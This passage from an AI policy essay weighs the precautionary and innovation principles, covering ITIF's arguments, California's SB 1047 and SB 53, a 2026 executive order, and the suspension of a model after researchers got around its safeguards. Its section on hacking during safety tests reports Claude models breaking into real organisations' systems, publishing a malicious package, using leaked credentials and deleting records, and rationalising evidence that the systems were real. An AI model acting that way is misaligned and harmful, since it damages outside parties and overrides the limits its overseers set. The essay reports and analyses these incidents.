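Corporate Europe Observatory's main charge is that industry invented the innovation principle to weaken regulation. The European Risk Forum, a lobby group whose members included British American Tobacco, Chevron, Dow and BASF, launched the principle in 2013. Switzerland's federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, ECNH (2019), gives the same origin. The Forum wanted officials to assess the effect on innovation whenever they considered new legislation. At a meeting in March 2015, it told European Commission officials that the EU's main chemicals law should trigger the principle. In May 2016, ministers from the member states endorsed the principle in formal conclusions that mentioned the precautionary principle only in a footnote.

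Defenders of the Forum's principle describe it in milder terms. Writing as chairman of BASF in *Does Europe dare to innovate?*, Bock (2014) said that precaution should come first where there is "real danger and unacceptable risk". But academics at the Catholic University of Leuven, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, objected that the principle considers only jobs, growth and competitiveness, although European law also protects consumers and the environment.

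This history is a good reason to watch how officials use the principle, but it does not make the principle wrong. A careful regulator should want to know how much innovation a rule would prevent, regardless of this history. The history is also little evidence about ITIF, whose version of the principle is a presumption that most innovations are beneficial, not a step in drafting laws.

The two sides have mostly not addressed each other's arguments, and none of these critics responds to the 2019 report by name. Scherer, Tutt, Kuziemski and Corporate Europe Observatory all published before it came out, and Rosner and Bakir were arguing against Thierer's idea of permissionless innovation.

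### How often the alarm is false

Castro and McLaughlin's stories about the Walkman and the passport chip suggest that fears of new technology usually prove unfounded. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, tried to find out how often this happens. They wrote for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, whose first volume collected cases in which governments ignored a warning. That volume's editors had also asked industry for cases in which governments acted on a false alarm, but received no suitable ones.

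Hansen and Tickner searched for false alarms, mainly in books by critics of regulation, and found 88 candidates. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists could later say with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the suspected risk did not exist. Only the American swine flu scare of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight met both conditions. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and for another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the others were alarms that governments never acted on, or cases in which the critics had defined the risk too narrowly.

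This is better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, and it suggests that critics of precaution have exaggerated their case. But four is the minimum number of false alarms, because any of the unsettled cases could still turn out to be one. The definition of a false alarm also excludes government overreactions to real risks, such as spending a fortune to remove a tiny one. It leaves out scares that governments ignored, too, like the one about passport chips. That may be reasonable in a study of regulation, but it makes the public look like a better judge of danger than it is. The response to one of the false alarms, swine flu, also caused some deaths.

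Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is "misplaced". They may be right about health and the environment, but their cases do not include AI, and nobody has done a similar count for it.

### Precaution has risks of its own

Sunstein's objection that regulation also creates risks would apply even if false alarms were rare. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, applies the objection to AI, whose benefits include help with developing vaccines and modelling how proteins fold. It also gives Sunstein's explanation for the appeal of precaution, which is that people hate losses more than they enjoy gains, so they notice the damage a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would miss without it.

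Defenders reply that precaution should be proportionate, as it is in the weak version of the principle. A proportionate regulator would not ban a hospital's diagnostic software just because it might make mistakes, but might require a trial first. This reply answers Sunstein's objection but limits the principle, because officials who weigh drawbacks against benefits can no longer decide a case by the principle alone. Under the principle, they still should not wait for scientific certainty before acting, which matters most when a harm is slow to appear.

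The economist Bronwyn Howell takes a third position in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. She argues that precautionary frameworks were designed for older AI models that analyse large datasets, and that they do not suit generative models such as ChatGPT. The European AI Act sorts applications by the risk that officials expect from them. This works for software that screens job applicants, but a chatbot has no single use to assess. Howell would regulate specific applications case by case.

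Howell's recommendation is close to ITIF's, but her reasons are different. Castro and McLaughlin think most AI is not dangerous enough to need precaution, while Howell thinks precaution is the wrong tool for this kind of AI, however dangerous it is. Her approach is weak where the danger comes from the model itself. If a model could help someone build a weapon, rules for its use in banks and hospitals would not prevent that.

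### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation with invented numbers makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose that reviewing a system before release costs 100 in delay, that the system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and that the review would catch half of such disasters. The review then prevents a disaster 2.5 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.5). It pays only if the disaster would cost more than 100 / 0.025, or 4,000. Different assumptions move that threshold a long way:

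| Change to the example | Review pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 4,000 |
| The chance of disaster is 1 percent | 20,000 |
| The review catches one disaster in ten | 20,000 |
| The review also blocks one in ten harmless systems, each worth 1,000 | 7,800 |
| Three quarters of the loss can be repaired afterwards | 16,000 |

Castro and McLaughlin could accept this arithmetic and still disagree with Tutt about which estimates to put into it. Tutt expects rare but grievous errors, and so a large loss, while Castro and McLaughlin expect modest harms and expensive reviews. Scherer questions the review itself, because running AI in public may be the only way to learn which kinds are harmful. If so, a review before release would catch few disasters.

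The last row of the table matters most for the innovation principle. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the bank can grant it later and compensate the applicant, so most of the loss is undone and waiting does little harm. If none of the harm can be repaired, the threshold stays at 4,000, and a large enough disaster justifies a review even when it is unlikely.

Compensation can't always undo a loss, however. When a driverless car kills someone, paying the family only moves part of the loss to the company. The prospect of paying can still make a company careful, but only about losses up to what it is worth. A startup with assets of 1,000 has no more to lose from a disaster that costs 4,000 than from one that costs 1,000. Scherer saw part of this problem and proposed a public fund to pay victims when the companies behind a certified system are insolvent. The fund would help victims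 but would not make the startup more careful.

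## How the argument was applied to AI licensing and frontier models

In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin were mostly defending software that does one task, such as driving a truck or matching faces. ITIF later used much the same argument against rules for general-purpose models, which can do thousands of tasks, including breaking into computers.

### From hiring software to AI licences

Omaar restated the case in August 2021 in *Principles to Promote Responsible Use of AI for Workforce Decisions*, a report on software that helps employers recruit and manage staff. She wrote that precautionary policies "limit the testing and use of AI, and even ban some applications", repeating the 2019 report's wording with "certain" changed to "some". In a statement quoted in Mello's *Think Tank Calls for Policymakers To Grow AI, Not Choke It* (2021), she added that "the dominant narrative around AI is one of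 fear", which also echoes the 2019 report.

Two of Omaar's eight principles mattered later: to regulate at the national level and to "focus regulation on employers, not AI vendors". The second makes sense for hiring because an employer can check whom the software rejects.

In May 2023, a few months into the chatbot boom, ITIF asked policymakers to put any regulation aimed at generative AI "temporarily on hold" until the panic passed. The same month, a Senate subcommittee discussed creating a national regulator to license companies that make AI. Omaar called the idea "seriously flawed" and adapted an argument from ITIF's 2019 report. Castro and McLaughlin had argued there that no single agency should regulate all human decisions, and that it was "equally ill-advised to have one agency regulate all algorithmic decision making". Omaar wrote that it was "equally ill-advised to have one agency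 regulate all AI".

The small change at the end weakens the argument. Omaar preferred existing regulators because harm in consumer finance looks very different from harm in healthcare. That is true of decisions about loans and treatments, but the senators were talking about the companies that build AI. A bank, a hospital and a hacker may all use the same model, and no sector's regulator is responsible for the hacker.

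### California's SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 to stop the most capable models from going out of control, or from helping people build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. The bill covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a measure of computation, and others of similar ability. Omaar responded in ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*.

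Omaar objected mainly to requiring developers to certify, before training a model and under penalty of perjury, that it was not dangerous. Developers that could not do so faced a nine-step regime that she considered impractical. She was right about certification, because developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do, a concession she quoted from a leading paper on frontier regulation. But the same uncertainty is one of the main reasons for precaution. She also went too far in suggesting that a developer might be guilty of a felony if someone misused its model in a way it could not have foreseen, since perjury normally requires stating something one knows to be false.

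The legislature changed the bill a good deal before passing it. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, describes the final text, which answered some of her objections and left others standing:

| Objection in February 2024 | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Developers certify a model before training it | Developers assess a model before using or releasing it |
| A false certification is perjury | No criminal penalty for perjury |
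| A new state division oversees frontier models | The attorney general enforces the law, and a nine-member board has a smaller role |
| Developers must be able to shut down every copy | The duty covers only models the developer controls |
| Data centres must monitor their customers | Operators of large computing clusters must still identify certain customers |
| A state makes the rules | A state still makes the rules |

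The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for his work on deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". He considered it light regulation because companies would write their own safety protocols. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it measured support and said that AI might have the potential for serious misuse in as little as one to three years. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among its opponents. Representative Zoe Lofgren objected that the bill dealt with "hypothetical rather than demonstrable risks", which is close to ITIF's complaint about precaution in general. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

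Omaar had also argued that Wiener was wrong to think federal action unlikely, pointing to the safety standards that the Commerce Department was developing under an order from President Biden. President Trump rescinded that order on his first day back in office. In September 2026, Liu (2026) found in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that federal AI bills were still stuck in partisan disputes. Wiener's forecast was more accurate than Omaar's. He had also said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own.

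### Good rules from the wrong government

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. It gives frontier developers 15 days to report a catastrophic safety incident, or 24 hours if anyone's life is in danger. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks and give whistleblowers a way to report anonymously.

In *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, Omaar approved of much of the law. She called incident reporting "vital" because it lets regulators learn from real failures instead of relying only on audits before release, and she praised the whistleblower protections. She criticized some details, saying that the revenue threshold singles out companies for being large rather than risky and that the computation threshold misses small but capable models. Still, she thought similar provisions in a federal law could have been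 a net improvement.

Omaar objected to the rules because a state had passed them. She argued that other states would copy the idea with different details, and that companies would spend money on compliance that they could have spent on innovation. She wanted federal preemption, a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. She also pointed out that California cannot police the misuse of a model in another state. That is a better argument for a national law than the cost of paperwork.

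Omaar's argument differs from the one in ITIF's 2019 report. She wrote that state action on AI safety harms innovation "by definition". By that reasoning, even a state law containing only ITIF's own recommendations would harm innovation.

In January 2026 Omaar made a similar case against New York's RAISE Act in *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*. She noted that the act covers the same large companies as California's SB 53 but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires them to name every owner with a stake of 5 percent or more and to pay for a new state oversight office. She argued that either California's rules are inadequate or New York's stricter rules are unnecessary.

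She gave no estimate of what the duplication costs. A company with $500 million in revenue can probably afford to file a second report, and it could meet both states' deadlines by following the shorter one. Fifty slightly different laws would be a nuisance, but nobody yet knows which reporting rules work best, and trying two versions is one way to find out. ITIF recommends pilot programmes for AI for much the same reason.

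### Castro against pre-approval

In March 2026, Castro was still warning against "regulating from a place of fear" in *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy* (Castro, 2026). In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, then said the Republican administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, which he compared to the FDA's review of drugs. Such a requirement would apply the strong version of the precautionary principle.

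Castro replied in May with *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He accepted that the concerns about hacking were "legitimate", a clear change from the dismissal of Musk in 2019, but thought pre-approval was the wrong response.

He began with the comparison to drugs. A drug acts physically on someone's body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or speech. American law lets publishers publish without permission and punishes fraud, defamation and incitement afterwards. The comparison to publishing works for a model that writes essays, and a government that could hold back a model might well try to influence the political opinions it expresses. The comparison works much less well for a model that breaks into a hospital's network, because a cyberattack, unlike fraud or defamation, can do harm without anyone believing it.

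Castro also argued that review would be slow. Companies develop models in months, he wrote, while safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Aircraft are about the least favourable comparison for review that he could have chosen. By contrast, the framework that the White House adopted in June asks for up to 30 days.

His third worry was politics. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Department of War, and he pointed out that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could have held up all of the company's new models.

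Finally, Castro expected pre-approval to burden American companies while foreign developers carried on, some of them releasing models that anyone can download. This is a serious problem for any permanent ban but less of one for a short delay. If foreign models are a few months behind, holding back an American one gives banks and hospitals that long to fix their software, as Castro wants them to do. He wrote that frontier AI "changed the economics of exploiting" systems that were already insecure.

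He instead wanted Congress to give more money to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) took the opposing view in a letter to President Trump on May 11. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that frontier models had become too important to national security to leave testing to developers' discretion. He proposed reviewing only developers that had spent at least $100 million on computation for frontier training in the past year or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI. These thresholds would exempt startups, but Omaar's complaint about judging companies by their size applies here too.

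To guard against politicisation, Carson proposed barring officials from reviewing a company's models if their agency was suing the company or in a contract dispute with it. The government would also publish its methods and findings. He wanted companies to report incidents whether or not they had released the model. He called review before release "necessary but insufficient" because unauthorised users had already got into Mythos while Anthropic was restricting access to it.

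### Executive Order 14409 and Claude Fable 5

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary scheme. It tells the National Security Agency to decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that nothing in the section creating this scheme authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers can therefore decline to take part.

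On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has much stronger safeguards against hacking. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

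The government was reacting to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the researchers' method had exposed several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it suggests that the directive did little to reduce people's ability to hack with AI.

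The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

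On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration approved a wide launch about 12 days later. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's compliance was voluntary "in name only", because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst kind of licensing, since the government acted after release and without a published threshold. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also called the government's role in choosing who gets early access "concerning", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

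The charge is mostly fair. Anthropic needed an actual licence to serve foreign users, and OpenAI in practice waited for permission. But the Center for American Progress goes slightly too far in calling the directive a "stark contradiction" of the executive order, because the order's disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, and the Commerce Department used export law instead. The disclaimer therefore offers developers little protection. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, so companies' rivals and customers cannot check whether it is applied equally.

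These events support Castro's fear of politicisation better than anything he could cite in May. But the government blocked a model in June even though the United States had no pre-approval law, so rejecting such a law does not keep politics out of releases. Unlike Castro, Anthropic concluded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

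Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for such a statute. He would make review mandatory, with decisions that expire and that the government can reverse, and he considers two ways to run it. CAISI could do the reviews, but its budget is only $15 million, and he wants it raised to at least $100 million. Using CAISI would also leave the decision inside the executive branch. The government could instead license private auditors, as two draft bills in Congress propose, including the Great American AI Act, but the companies would pay their own auditors, who might be lenient. Sexton notes that neither bill requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should reach the public.

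Sexton and Castro both want CAISI to have more money, and both think that government review can be slow and political. Castro concludes that the government should not have the power to block a release. Sexton argues that it already has that power and should have to follow rules when using it.

### Hacking during safety tests

Some of the frontier-model risks that Lofgren called hypothetical in 2024, with some justification, had materialised by the summer of 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that the company runs before release. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but an outside partner's faulty set-up had left them connected.

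In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a real security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

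Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models seem better, although a simulation is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

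Specific problems have now occurred, so policymakers no longer have a reason to wait before writing narrow rules for this kind of testing, even on Castro and McLaughlin's most cautious formulation. The incidents are not catastrophes, though, and Sexton, who wants mandatory review, still calls AI's catastrophic effects "theoretical".

The incidents are also weak support for pre-approval, because the harm happened during testing and a decision about release would have come too late to prevent it. Anthropic admits that its audits had not warned of behaviour this serious. Its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A rule that dangerous tests must run on isolated computers would have helped more here than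 a licence.

Incident reporting, which both Omaar and Carson support, would help other companies avoid the same mistake, but only after someone notices the mistake. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

### Operators and developers

Algorithmic accountability penalises the operator of a system rather than its developer. It handles these incidents better than one might expect because Anthropic was running its own models and so was both. A regulator could ask whether the company had checked that the exercises were cut off from the internet, and penalise it for the damage if it had not.

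The framework is much less useful once a model is on sale. The developer of a model like Fable 5 makes many of the important decisions, including which requests the model refuses and who can use the version with fewer safeguards, and a customer cannot repair a weak filter. The law can already punish a criminal operator, but he may be in another country or unable to pay for the harm.

ITIF's own proposals have moved toward placing duties on developers. In 2021 Omaar wanted regulation to focus on employers rather than vendors, but the parts of SB 53 she praised in 2025 impose duties on developers. Castro's plan for CAISI also depends on developers handing over their models. Neither Omaar nor Castro explains how these positions fit with the rule in ITIF's 2019 report.

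Open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers, are an even harder case for the argument. In autumn 2026 the Center for Data Innovation urged the European Union to remove regulatory barriers to open models, which it sees as Europe's best chance of leading in AI. Anthropic was able to switch off Fable 5, but a developer cannot do that once thousands of people have copied its model, and users can strip out the safeguards. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer could have prevented the harm only before release.
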